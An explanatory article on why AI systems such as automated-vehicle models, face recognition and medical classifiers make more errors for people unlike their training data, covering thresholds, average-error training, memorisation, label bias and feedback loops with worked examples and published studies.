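# Why AI systems fail people who differ from their training data, and what large deployments show

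## What does it mean to fall outside the norm of the training data?

Most AI systems learn from training data, which consists of records of people and events, such as photographs, voice recordings, medical files or film of street traffic. The kinds of people and situations that make up most of this data are the training-set norm, and a system tends to make more mistakes on people who fall outside it. Companies and governments now use these systems at borders, in clinics, in ration shops and on the road.

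An often-repeated example comes from Jutta Treviranus, who founded and directs an inclusive design research centre at OCAD University in Toronto. She described it at length in *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), an interview on the podcast This is HCD. By her account, a Canadian transport ministry asked her team to test several learning models for automated vehicles. Each model processed a scene at an intersection and returned a decision, such as proceed, stop or turn. Treviranus gave them footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The friend is fast and efficient, but strangers who meet her in the road often think she has lost control and try to push her back to the side she came from. Every model returned "proceed", and Treviranus says the cars would have run her friend over on a real street.

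The developers reassured Treviranus that the models only needed more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. They added it, and some overrepresented wheelchair users in the examples. When she ran the test again, the models made the same decision with greater confidence. She attributes this to the new examples, which showed people in wheelchairs moving forwards. Someone crossing backwards faces the kerb they have just left, so a model that predicts movement in the direction a wheelchair faces would forecast that the person is about to leave the road.

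This is her report of what she saw, not a published experiment. She names no software and gives no count of trials or images, and the details vary between tellings. In the podcast, the test took place in 2013. Treviranus dated it to 2015 in *We Count*, a talk to a web standards workshop during the pandemic. *AI som inte diskriminerar* (2019), an article from Funktionsrätt Sverige, a Swedish disability federation, gives the year as 2016 and calls the friend Alice. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) described a friend called Adam, a man with cerebral palsy who travels in the same way. She predicted that machines would misunderstand him but mentioned no test. The name may have been changed to protect someone's privacy. The date matters more, because driving software changed a good deal between 2013 and 2016.

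The explanation is also Treviranus's own, and she introduces it with the words "I can only presume" in a 2018 telling quoted in *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019). *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for an American disability rights organisation, treats the story as anecdotal evidence and adds that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person, which Treviranus does not say in the podcast. The difference matters because more pictures of wheelchairs ought to have helped if the software could not pick out a person in one, but if it saw her and predicted the wrong direction, more pictures of ordinary wheelchair users could make the prediction worse.

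### How a system learns from examples

The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines training data as data used to train a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". These parameters are adjustable numbers inside the software, sometimes billions of them. In supervised learning, the most common method, each example comes with a label giving the answer the developers want. The software produces an output for each example, and a training program measures how far that output is from the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers stop the training and use the system on people who were not in the training data. Moura points out that good results on the training data do not guarantee good results in use, and that a system may behave unpredictably in situations the examples left out.

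A toy calculation shows how more data could raise confidence in a wrong forecast. Suppose a program uses film of wheelchairs to estimate the chance that the next one will move the way its user faces. Laplace's rule of succession divides the number of forward-moving chairs plus one by the total number of chairs plus two. After 20 clips, all of them forward, the estimate is 21/22, or about 95%. After 2,000 clips, all forward, it is 2,001/2,002, or 99.95%. The estimate has probably improved for wheelchair users in general, but it has got worse for Treviranus's friend. Replacing one of the 2,000 clips with a clip of her would lower it only to 99.9%.

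Real driving models are much richer than this toy model. Automated vehicles carry radar and laser sensors as well as cameras. Software that measured the chair's movement from one moment to the next, and gave that measurement enough weight, could forecast her path correctly however rare she was in the training data. The toy model shows only that adding examples of typical members of a group does not necessarily help an atypical member.

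### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The "confidence" in the story is a score for how strongly the software's calculation favours one answer. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match or raises an alarm.

This is easiest to see in face recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, tests face recognition algorithms that companies and universities submit. An algorithm turns each photograph into a template, a numerical description of the face, and compares two templates to produce a score. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) counts a score at or above a threshold as a match.

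Two errors are then possible. A false positive is a yes when the truth is no, as when the algorithm matches photographs of two different people. A false negative is a no when the truth is yes: two photographs show the same person and the algorithm fails to match them. For a threshold T, the rates are

- false match rate = comparisons of different people that score T or more ÷ all comparisons of different people
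- false non-match rate = comparisons of the same person that score below T ÷ all comparisons of the same person

Raising the threshold T lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, until the system rejects everyone. As long as some pairs of strangers score higher than some pairs of photographs of the same person, no threshold can eliminate both errors, so whoever sets it must trade one against the other. Pedestrian detection in cars involves the same tradeoff, since a high threshold makes the car miss pedestrians and a low one makes it brake for plastic bags.

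NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) treats the match threshold as the deployer's choice, based on the security aims of the application. It also notes that false match rates vary with the ethnicity, age and sex of the people being compared. A border agency that sets one threshold for everybody may therefore still wrongly match strangers more often in one group than in another.

How much an error matters depends on the task. Verification compares a person with one stored record to confirm that they are who they claim to be. NIST cites unlocking a smartphone and checking a passport as examples. Identification searches for a person among many records, as when police compare a face from a security camera with a database of mugshots. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act makes the same distinction.

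Identification multiplies the chances of a false positive because it compares one face with many. In its 2019 work, NIST set thresholds at which 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people in a set of mugshots produced a match. At that setting, an impostor who holds up one stolen passport has a very small chance of getting through. But a search for a stranger's face in a database of 100,000 other people returns three false matches on average at the same rate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000, or about 95%. Operators of large searches therefore need a much stricter threshold, which produces more false negatives.

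Searches also differ in whether the person is expected to be in the database. A 2021 NIST study of airport boarding distinguished searches where the person is expected to be there, such as a gate's check of travellers against the passenger list, from those where the person is presumed not to be, such as a casino's check for compulsive gamblers. A false negative at the gate delays a passenger with a valid ticket. At the casino, a false negative lets in a listed gambler, while a false positive stops a visitor who isn't on the list.

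### Four ways of being outside the norm

"Outside the norm" covers at least four situations, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

A person may belong to an under-represented group, meaning one that makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the people the system encounters in use. Whittaker and colleagues argue that if the footage for training a pedestrian detector contains no mobility scooters or wheelchairs, the detector will probably fail to recognise their users as pedestrians. The obvious remedy is to collect more examples of the group. Because the definition compares shares, a group that makes up 1% of the population and 1% of the data is not under-represented, even though the system has trained on few examples of it. Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, argues that even full proportional representation leaves disabled people outweighed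 by the average.

Treviranus's friend is an outlier, a person whose data is unlike nearly everyone else's. She uses a wheelchair, but a developer could film many wheelchair users and never meet anyone who travels as she does. The Inclusive Design Research Centre, which Treviranus directs, describes another outlier, an employee who works in short bursts with assistive tools. Software that scores staff against common patterns of typing speed and working hours may mark this person down, however good the work is. Even when an outlier's data is collected, it may be removed before training, because analysts often "clean" the data and, as Treviranus explains, throw out unusual cases as noise. Keeping those cases would help a little, but the centre advises organisations not to rely on AI at all for people or situations outside the range of the training data. To follow that advice, organisations must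 notice when a person is outside that range, which is hard when the software returns a confident score. They also need another way to provide the service.

Other people were within the norm when their data was recorded but have changed since. The Developer's *Design by AI*, an article based on an interview with Treviranus, mentions pregnancy and laser eye surgery as moments when almost anyone can stray from the average. A more ordinary case is a traveller whose face has aged nine years since her passport photograph was taken. The training data may contain thousands of faces like hers, but her own photograph is out of date, so she needs a new one. Change can also affect a whole population, as when a camera system trained before a pandemic is used on people wearing masks. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives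 in use, and they usually respond by testing the system again on current data and retraining it. Some changes happen too quickly for a new photograph or retraining to help. Whittaker and colleagues note that a disabling condition can come and go within a single day.

Finally, the records may include a person but describe them wrongly. Suppose the workers who label street footage tag a woman in a powered wheelchair as a vehicle. Whittaker and colleagues quote the disability scholar Karen Nakamura, who suspects that the people who train driving systems misrecognise wheelchair users, just as human drivers do. Errors of this sort are called label bias when they affect one group more than others. Extra footage does not help if the same workers label it in the same way, so someone has to correct the labels. Testing may also miss the problem, because a test that uses the same faulty labels will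 count the system's mistake as a correct answer.

In practice these situations overlap, and most measurements do not distinguish between them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, for instance, summarises how the two error rates vary by age, sex and race. A high false negative rate among old people might mean that the developers trained on few old faces, that the stored photographs were out of date, or that poor record-keeping had left some photographs under the wrong name. The rate alone does not show which, so an agency that responds by buying more training photographs may be fixing the wrong problem.

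### Smart technology and the effect of scale

This applies especially to "smart" technology, a loose term. 8 80 Cities' *Smart Cities Are Making Us Dumber* says that "smart city" has no single definition, but that it is generally agreed to involve electronic sensors whose data helps to manage a city's assets and resources. In a wider sense, smart technology also includes biometric checks, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily features, and automated decisions built into ordinary services. Examples include a camera that monitors a crossing, a fingerprint reader in a ration shop and a program that ranks job applicants. People often encounter these systems without having chosen them.

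A system that fails 1% of its users fails a million people if 100 million use it. The published rate is 1% whether those failures are random or fall on the same people every time, but the difference matters a great deal when people try again. If each attempt fails by chance, independently of the last, a second try fails for only 1% of the million, or 10,000 people. If the system fails the same people every time, because their fingerprints are worn or their speech is unusual, a second try helps none of them.

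Several such systems may also fail the same person. Treviranus calls this cumulative harm in a podcast interview published by This is HCD. Under rules that ignore any harm below a set level, each system passes its own review, even though someone turned away by the hiring software, the benefits check and the door scanner has lost far more than any one of those reviews would record.

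## Why does a system that is accurate on average fail unusual people?

People can go missing from a system's data before any training starts, and Boston's Street Bump app is the usual example. In 2012, the city built the version of the app that it used. While someone drove, their phone's motion sensor detected jolts and its GPS receiver recorded the locations, which let the city map bad road surfaces without anyone having to report them. The app could collect data only from drivers with smartphones, though the City of Boston's *Street Bump* page includes the remark that "everybody has a smartphone".

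Reich (2013), in *Street Bumps, Big Data, and Educational Inequality*, describes a talk in which Kate Crawford, then a visiting professor at MIT, used the Street Bump app to show how big data could magnify inequality. CRN's *MIT Professor* quotes her as saying only that areas with older residents "might get fewer resources". A year later, Nextgov's *Big data policy preview reveals equity concerns* (2014) stated as fact that the app had steered city services towards richer parts of town.

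The White House (2014) gave a different account in its review of big data. It reported that the Street Bump team saw the problem before launch and gave the app first to the city's road inspectors, who cover all neighbourhoods equally, and later added data from the public. This account relies on one interview with the former project manager and includes no count of repairs by neighbourhood. Street Bump shows how a gap in the data can arise, but it is poor evidence that such a gap harmed anyone.

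Phone location data provides better evidence. SafeGraph, an American company, collected locations from about 47 million phones through apps whose users had agreed to share them, and public health agencies used the data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company had checked for missing groups by assigning each phone the racial mix of the neighbourhood where it was on most nights, and concluded that its coverage was good. But in a neighbourhood where half the residents are black, black residents may not own half the phones in the data.

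In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) checked SafeGraph's phone-based visit counts against voting records from North Carolina's 2018 election, which list each voter's polling place, age and race. They matched 539,607 voters at 558 polling places to the visit counts. For each place, they took the number of phones on election day, subtracted the average of the day before and the day after, and divided by the number of voters. This ratio, the coverage, fell as the share of voters over 65 rose (a rank correlation of −0.14) and as the share of non-white voters rose (−0.11). These correlations are weak, but both were more negative than on any of the 40 ordinary weekdays used for comparison.

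Even weak correlations can shift a lot of resources. If an agency had handed out masks in proportion to phone traffic, the polling places with older and less white voters would have received 13% of them instead of 21%, a shortfall of 37%. Places with younger and whiter voters would have received a third too many. The finding is about places, because SafeGraph did not release data on individual phones. The age gap is easy to explain, because 96% of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone in 2019, compared with 53% of those over 65. Ownership hardly differed between white and black Americans (82% and 79%), so the racial gap might instead come from differences in how people use apps or share their locations.

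Replacing phones with another method may only change which problems are missed. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* compares residents' complaints in one Boston neighbourhood with road defects found by a vehicle carrying cameras and laser sensors. Of 1,000 sampled complaints, 79 were within 50 metres of a detected defect. Some of the mismatch arose because the complaints covered 14 years and the vehicle data was a snapshot, so a pothole filled years earlier could not match. But residents also rarely reported the fine cracks that made up most of the vehicle's detections.

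### The average as a target

Suppose the data does include everyone, in the right proportions. Training can still fail a minority, because it usually looks for the rule with the lowest average error over all the examples. If the population consists of several groups, that average is

average error = (share of group 1 × error of group 1) + (share of group 2 × error of group 2) + …

When a system is trained to minimize average error, each group's error counts only in proportion to the group's size. The system can therefore have a low average error and a high error for a small group, which *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls "representation disparity."

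Consider a pedestrian light that must give everyone the same time to cross. Of the people who use it, 95% need 10 seconds and 5% need 20. If the designer measures error as the square of the difference between the time given, t, and the time needed, then

average error = 0.95 × (t − 10)² + 0.05 × (t − 20)²

The average squared error is smallest when the light lasts 10.5 seconds, the mean crossing time. The squared error is then 0.25 for the majority, who need 10 seconds, and 90.25 for the minority, who need 20, for an average of 4.75. Someone who sees only that average can't tell that the light turns red 9.5 seconds too early for one person in 20. A 20-second light would let everybody cross, but its average squared error is 95, which is 20 times worse by this measure.

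Slow walkers are not under-represented in this example, and a larger sample with the same mix would give the same answer.

Squared error is part of the problem because it counts ten seconds too many as just as bad as ten too few. A designer could instead count each second of unnecessary waiting as 1 and each missing second as a larger number, w. Between 10 and 20 seconds, lengthening the light by a second then adds 0.95 to the average penalty for waiting and subtracts 0.05 × w from the average penalty for missing time. The best time is 20 seconds if w is more than 19, but 10 seconds if w is less than 19, which gives slow walkers no extra time. The best time therefore depends on how much worse it is to be stranded in the road than to wait at the kerb, and a program cannot work that out from a list of crossing times.

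### Separate answers for separate groups

Most modern systems can give different people different answers. A light with a camera could allow 20 seconds when it detects a walking frame. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, set out when this is possible. For an input x, such as an image, an outcome y and groups a,

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x), summed over the groups

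The first factor is the right prediction for a member of group a, and the second is the probability, given the image, that the person belongs to that group. When the image makes the group obvious, one of these probabilities is close to 1, and a flexible model can learn a separate rule for each group. When the image gives no information about the group, the model blends the groups' predictions in the same way for everyone, weighted by group size. It therefore predicts 10.5 seconds again for a person who walks slowly because of a heart condition that the camera can't see.

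Some medical images reveal much more about a patient than others. Jones and Glocker trained programs to predict patients' sex from medical images and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.98 for chest X-rays and 0.64 for photographs of the back of the eye.

Being recognisable can hurt a group whose labels are wrong, because a model that can learn a separate rule for the group can also learn its label errors. In a second experiment, the researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, then trained models to detect disease. When group membership was hard to detect from the images, the mislabelled group suffered no statistically significant loss of accuracy, apparently because the models learned one rule for everybody, based mostly on the other group's correct labels. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy as group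 membership became easier to detect.

Even with correct labels, a system has to learn a separate rule for a small group from few examples. The standard error of an estimated average, which measures its uncertainty, is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of the number of examples. Suppose crossing times have a standard deviation of 3 seconds within each group. The standard error is 3/√950, or about 0.10 seconds, for 950 fast walkers. For 50 slow walkers it is 3/√50, or about 0.42 seconds, which is √19 or about 4.4 times as large. If the developers collect 100 times as much data in the same proportions, both errors shrink to a tenth and the ratio remains 4.4.

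Fifty examples are plenty for estimating a single number, since an uncertainty of 0.42 seconds hardly matters to a pedestrian. But a real system must also learn how members of each group look from behind, at night, in rain, or half hidden by a parked van. If the 50 examples are spread evenly over 25 such conditions, there are only two for each, and the standard error within a condition rises to 2.1 seconds.

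### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, provide a way to keep these problems apart. They split the error of each group into three parts:

error of a group = noise + bias + variance

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the information recorded.
- Bias, which here has a purely statistical meaning, is the error that comes from the difference between that best rule and the typical rule the method learns.
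- Variance is the error that arises because the learned rule changes from one training sample to the next.

With squared error, the three parts add up to the total error. (For yes-or-no answers, the formula needs extra weights because random variation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.) If crossing times have the 3-second spread and the light is fixed at 10.5 seconds, the error for slow walkers consists of a noise of 9, which is 3 squared, and a bias of 90.25. Once the camera can pick them out and the model learns their average from 50 examples, the bias disappears and a variance of only 0.18 replaces it. The noise of 9 remains until somebody measures something else about each person, such as their speed over the first few steps.

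More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new kinds of measurement reduce noise. If noise differs between two groups, a model can equalise their errors only with extra information or by making predictions worse for someone.

Chen and colleagues tried the split on a model trained to predict from census records who earned more than $50,000 a year, using a dataset of 32,561 people. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. From the trend, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Much of the gap was among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the men. The researchers suggest that the recorded facts may explain men's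 pay better than women's in those jobs, and that finer job categories might help.

The second case shows that group size does not explain every difference in accuracy. It used hospital notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. The error was highest for patients recorded as "Other", a group more than four times as large as the Hispanic one.

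### Why rare cases have to be memorised

Variance is highest when a kind of person appears in the training data exactly once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that ignoring these cases makes a model less accurate overall, even though a single odd example could easily be a mistake.

He treats each category in the data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, include different species seen from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones, called the "long tail", together make up a substantial part of the data. A model may be unable to classify members of a subpopulation correctly until it has seen at least one example.

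In a sample of n examples, some subpopulations will appear only once. A few of these are so rare that another member will probably never turn up in use, so learning the example doesn't help. Others have a frequency of around 1 in n, so more members will turn up, and learning the single example helps with all of them. Because the sample doesn't show which examples are useful, the model has to learn the useless ones as well, including some with wrong labels, to get the useful cases right.

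Feldman defines this memorisation precisely:

memorisation of an example = chance of getting it right after training with it − chance of getting it right after training without it

A value near 1 means that the model could not have predicted the answer from the rest of the data. Feldman considers a sample of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples are each the only one from their subpopulation. In his example with ten categories, the lowest achievable error rate is around 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

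That result is about an idealised model of data, but Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Retraining a model without each photograph in turn would have taken far too long, so they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the collection. They then compared models trained with and without each photograph to estimate how much each one was memorised. About 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Removing them all reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% reduced it by 2.6.

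The average difference of 0.8 points is small, but Feldman and Zhang found 1,298 test photographs, about 2.6% of the test set, for which the chance of a correct answer depended substantially on one memorised training photograph. In most of the pairs they looked at, the two photographs were clearly similar. Likewise, the system works for some unusual people because someone like them happened to be in the training data.

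Measures that limit memorisation therefore harm rare groups more. Feldman names model compression, which shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and privacy methods that prevent a model from depending on any one person's record. Removing unusual records before training, the "cleaning" that Treviranus objects to, should have a similar effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, cites further support from language data, but warns that memorisation is harmful when many labels are wrong and that the theory may not apply to more typical datasets. Memorisation also does not help people when the training data includes no one like them.

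### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Software often fails to give a low confidence score when it classifies someone unlike anyone in its training data, so an operator may not know to step in. A typical classifier divides 100% among a fixed list of answers, and that list doesn't include "unlike anything in the training data."

A small example shows how the score can even rise. Suppose a program predicts from speed alone whether a person will clear the road before the lights change. It has trained on people moving at between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, and has settled on the formula

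confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−4 × (speed − 1)))

The program's confidence that a person will get across is 50% at 1 metre per second and 88% at 1.5. When a child on a scooter rides in circles in the middle of the road at 3 metres per second, the program's confidence that the child will get across is 99.97%. This confidence depends on how far an input lies from the dividing line between the two answers, and the child is far from that line as well as from all the training data.

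Large neural networks do far more complicated calculations, but many end with a similar step. Ordinary training corrects their scores only on the training examples, so nothing in it lowers the scores for inputs unlike those examples. Unfamiliar inputs sometimes get low scores anyway, but developers cannot count on it.

Checking a system's confidence scores against its results may not reveal the problem. Developers call a system calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the cases where it gives 90% confidence. It would still be right on about 90% of those cases overall if it were right 92% of the time for a majority that made up 95% of them and only half the time for everyone else.

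Developers can also add a separate check for whether an input resembles the training data. A simple check would catch the scooter, because its speed is outside the range in that data. Treviranus's friend would be harder to catch, because a wheelchair, a person and a crossing are all familiar and only the direction of travel is unusual.

### When badly served users leave

Many companies retrain their systems on data from current users, and this can make a small gap grow. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the process with a simple rule for each group:

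users next round = users now × fraction who stay + newcomers

When a system makes more errors for a group, a larger share of that group's users leave. Suppose the share who leave each round equals the error rate, and two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round. A group with a constant error rate of 5% settles at 20,000 users, because 5% of 20,000 is 1,000, so as many users leave as join. A group with a constant error rate of 10% settles at 10,000. This second group then supplies a third of the training data instead of half, so its data has less influence on the next model. Its error rate may then rise, causing more of its members to leave.

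The process can begin from a fair start. In one of the paper's simulations, the two groups begin at the same size and the first model serves both well. Chance makes one group slightly smaller, retraining then favours the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group has almost vanished from the data. The paper also shows mathematically that an equal split can be unstable, so that a small imbalance grows, when improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other.

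The evidence from people is less direct. The researchers built text autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, varying the proportion written in African-American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets in that dialect or in standard American English, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the 1,000 responses in their formula to calculate what would happen over time. Nobody left a service, and people who say they would give up an autocomplete tool may keep using it.

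The loop also depends on users being able to choose another service. A traveller at an automated border gate cannot do that, but she could still drop out of the data if the gate failed to match her and the operator kept only photographs from successful matches for retraining.

### Whether larger models close the gap

The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 train on far more data than any system described so far, which should in principle help with rare cases. If one person in 50,000 belongs to a certain subpopulation, a random sample of 50,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one from it. For a sample of 500,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. But the larger sample still has a 37% chance of missing a subpopulation of one in 500,000. These figures also hold only for random samples, and a company that collects ten times as much text or video from the internet still gets little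 from people who seldom go online.

Larger models might also make better use of the rare examples in their training data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare features memorised separately. If that holds for driving software, a model trained on a few examples of wheelchair users and a few of people walking backwards might respond correctly to Treviranus's friend, even if no one in its training data travelled as she does.

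A group's share of the new data can matter less when the model has already been trained on other data, but *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found this for some groups but not others.

Scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data, are the usual evidence that larger models are better. They normally track average error, so they can't show whether a larger model is better for everyone. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) argues that they can hide persistently poor results for particular communities. Suppose a larger model cuts the error rate from 9.5% to 5% for 95% of users but leaves it at 20% for the other 5%. The average falls from 10% to just under 6%, while the minority's error rate rises from about twice the majority's to four times as high.

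## Is missing data really the cause?

People usually explain a system's mistakes on a minority by saying that its developers collected too few examples of that minority. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of students still learning English, applies this reasoning to high-scoring learners, who make up too small a share of the training data to influence the program much. If a lack of examples is the only cause, adding more should fix the mistakes.

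Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this view in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*. They merged several collections of face photographs into a balanced dataset and trained a standard program on it to classify gender. The largest gap between racial groups in the true positive rate (the share of actual cases that a program recognises) was less than half the gap with the next-best dataset. But the merged dataset also contained different photographs, so balance may not explain the whole improvement.

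In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by keeping the source of the images the same and changing only the mix of men and women. They trained programs to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using seven training sets that ranged from all men to all women, and tested every program on equal numbers of men and women. Programs trained mostly on men were more accurate for men. When the training set was half men and half women, the standard program performed about equally well for both.

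The results for age were different. Accuracy was highest for patients aged 50 or younger and lowest for those over 80, even when the over-80s supplied 35% of the training images and the youngest group only 5%. The researchers suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of cancer in older skin. If they are right, more photographs of old skin will not close the gap, though a different kind of image might. The study was exploratory and included no significance tests, and the patterns changed somewhat on images from other collections.

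### Removing a group altogether

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, ran a harsher test on seven datasets. They removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data, and repeated each experiment ten times. In a separate experiment, they kept everyone in the training data but changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative.

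The table shows how many percentage points the disadvantaged group's true positive rate was below the other group's. The last column shows how well a program could guess a person's group from the rest of the data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction, and groups compared | Full data | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | Guessing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income: women and men | 8 | 21 | 21 | 0.93 |
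| High income: unmarried and married | 36 | 29 | 43 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending: black and white defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 0.69 |
| Low crime: other and white communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 0.98 |
| Employment: other and white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.68 |
| Good credit: people up to 25 and over 25 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Disease on chest X-rays: women and men | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions: dark and light skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 0.89 |

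In most rows, removing the whole group barely changed the gap. The clear exceptions were income by sex and the chest X-rays. With the income data, the gap was still only 9 points after the researchers removed 80% of the women, but it jumped to 21 when they removed the rest. The dataset contains more than 10,000 women, so the remaining fifth was well over a thousand people, which was apparently enough to keep the gap small. With the X-rays, women made up nearly half of the training set, so removing them also nearly halved its size. The model then detected 39% of the disease in women instead of 44%.

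The skin photographs are a less obvious exception. The change in the true positive gap was too small to be statistically significant. But Ceccon and colleagues also compared balanced accuracy, which averages the true positive rate with the equivalent rate for negative cases. On that measure, people with light skin went from 1 point behind people with dark skin to 3 points ahead when the researchers removed photographs of dark skin from the training data, a statistically significant change.

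In the "full data" column, unmarried high earners were 36 points behind married ones. The training data included every unmarried person available, so their absence cannot have caused that gap. Removing unmarried people from the training data reduced the gap to 29 points, and the model recognised 37% of unmarried high earners instead of 29%. A likely reason is that only 7% of the unmarried people in the dataset had high incomes, compared with 45% of the married people, so a model trained on both groups could learn to predict a low income for anyone who seemed unmarried.

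### Wrong labels and proxies

Changing a fifth of the group's positive labels to negative produced a gap at least as large as removing the group did in all eight comparisons. In four of them, the increase over the gap with the full data was statistically significant. When Ceccon and colleagues changed all the positive labels, the gap reached 55 points for income by sex and 48 for the X-rays. That test is extreme, since it labels every woman in the training data as not earning a high income. The 20% version is closer to what might happen in practice, for example when doctors miss a disease more often in one group and the hospital's records list those patients as healthy.

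The harm from wrong labels depended on how easily a model could infer which group a person belonged to. The researchers withheld sex, ethnicity and the other group attributes from the models, but the remaining data often contains proxies for them. In the datasets where group was easiest to infer, the wrong labels lowered the mislabelled group's true positive rate and barely changed the other group's. As the researchers removed the strongest proxies from the income data one at a time, the same label errors widened the gap between the groups less.

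The label errors did harm even when the proxies were weak. With all the labels changed in the reoffending data, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly cleared fell from 68% to 7% among black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. The gap narrowed slightly because the model had become nearly useless for both groups.

Jones and Glocker obtained a similar result in the experiment described earlier, in which they relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and group, they trained ten models on the wrong labels and ten on the original ones. They found significant losses only where a program could identify the group with a score above 0.9, which in their data meant chest X-rays. In one X-ray dataset split by sex, the correctly labelled group lost accuracy as well. The researchers think the model had learned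 a separate rule for each sex, which left fewer examples for each rule. Where groups were hard to tell apart, the other group's correct labels prevented significant losses in the mislabelled one, but not in the reoffending data after Ceccon and colleagues had changed every positive label in a large group.

Labels can also record the wrong thing, as when a US health algorithm used the cost of patients' care to stand in for how ill they were. Collecting more records of the same kind then adds more wrong labels. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when labels are biased, a group may be better off if developers leave it out of the training data. With 20% of the labels changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. But only the difference for marital status was clearly larger than the variation between runs, so this is weak support for excluding anyone, and correcting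 the labels is the more obvious response.

### How much a group's own examples add

An earlier study asked how a group's error changes as the data grows. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed the formula

error of a group ≈ a × (examples from the group)^−p + b × (all examples)^−q + c

The first term shrinks only when developers add examples from the group itself, the second shrinks when they add examples from anyone, and c remains however much data they collect. The group gains as much from other people's data as from its own if a is close to zero, and only from its own data if b is close to zero.

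The exponent p determines how much the first term shrinks as a group's data grows. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over, p was estimated at 0.20, so doubling the number of these patients would reduce the term by 13%. For women in the census income data, p was about 0.02, so doubling their number would reduce it by only 1%. This fits the later finding that removing 80% of the women from that data made little difference. The researchers warn against taking these estimates literally, because quite different values can fit the same results.

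Rolf and colleagues also kept the size of the training set constant and varied its mix from all one group to all the other. For skin lesions, the overall error rose sharply when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the training set. For pictures of animals and vehicles, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10%. Between the extremes, the overall error hardly changed, although the error for each group could change a good deal. A developer therefore has some freedom to adjust the mix to help the worse-served group without raising the overall error much.

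Under the formula, over-representing small groups can make sense even when only average performance matters, because a model usually learns more from the thousandth example of a small group than from the hundred-thousandth of a large one. If two groups are equally hard to learn and p is 1, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group that makes up 10% of the population should then make up √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9), or 25%, of the training data.

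More data can also make a model worse. The largest source of skin images in the study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and every lesion in it was benign. Including those images in training lowered the model's score on images from the other sources from 0.905 to 0.890, where 1 is perfect.

The best mix was hard to predict. The researchers used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy, to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, their choice served the worse-off genre better than equal shares did. But for a training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten trials.

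### Why some groups need their own examples

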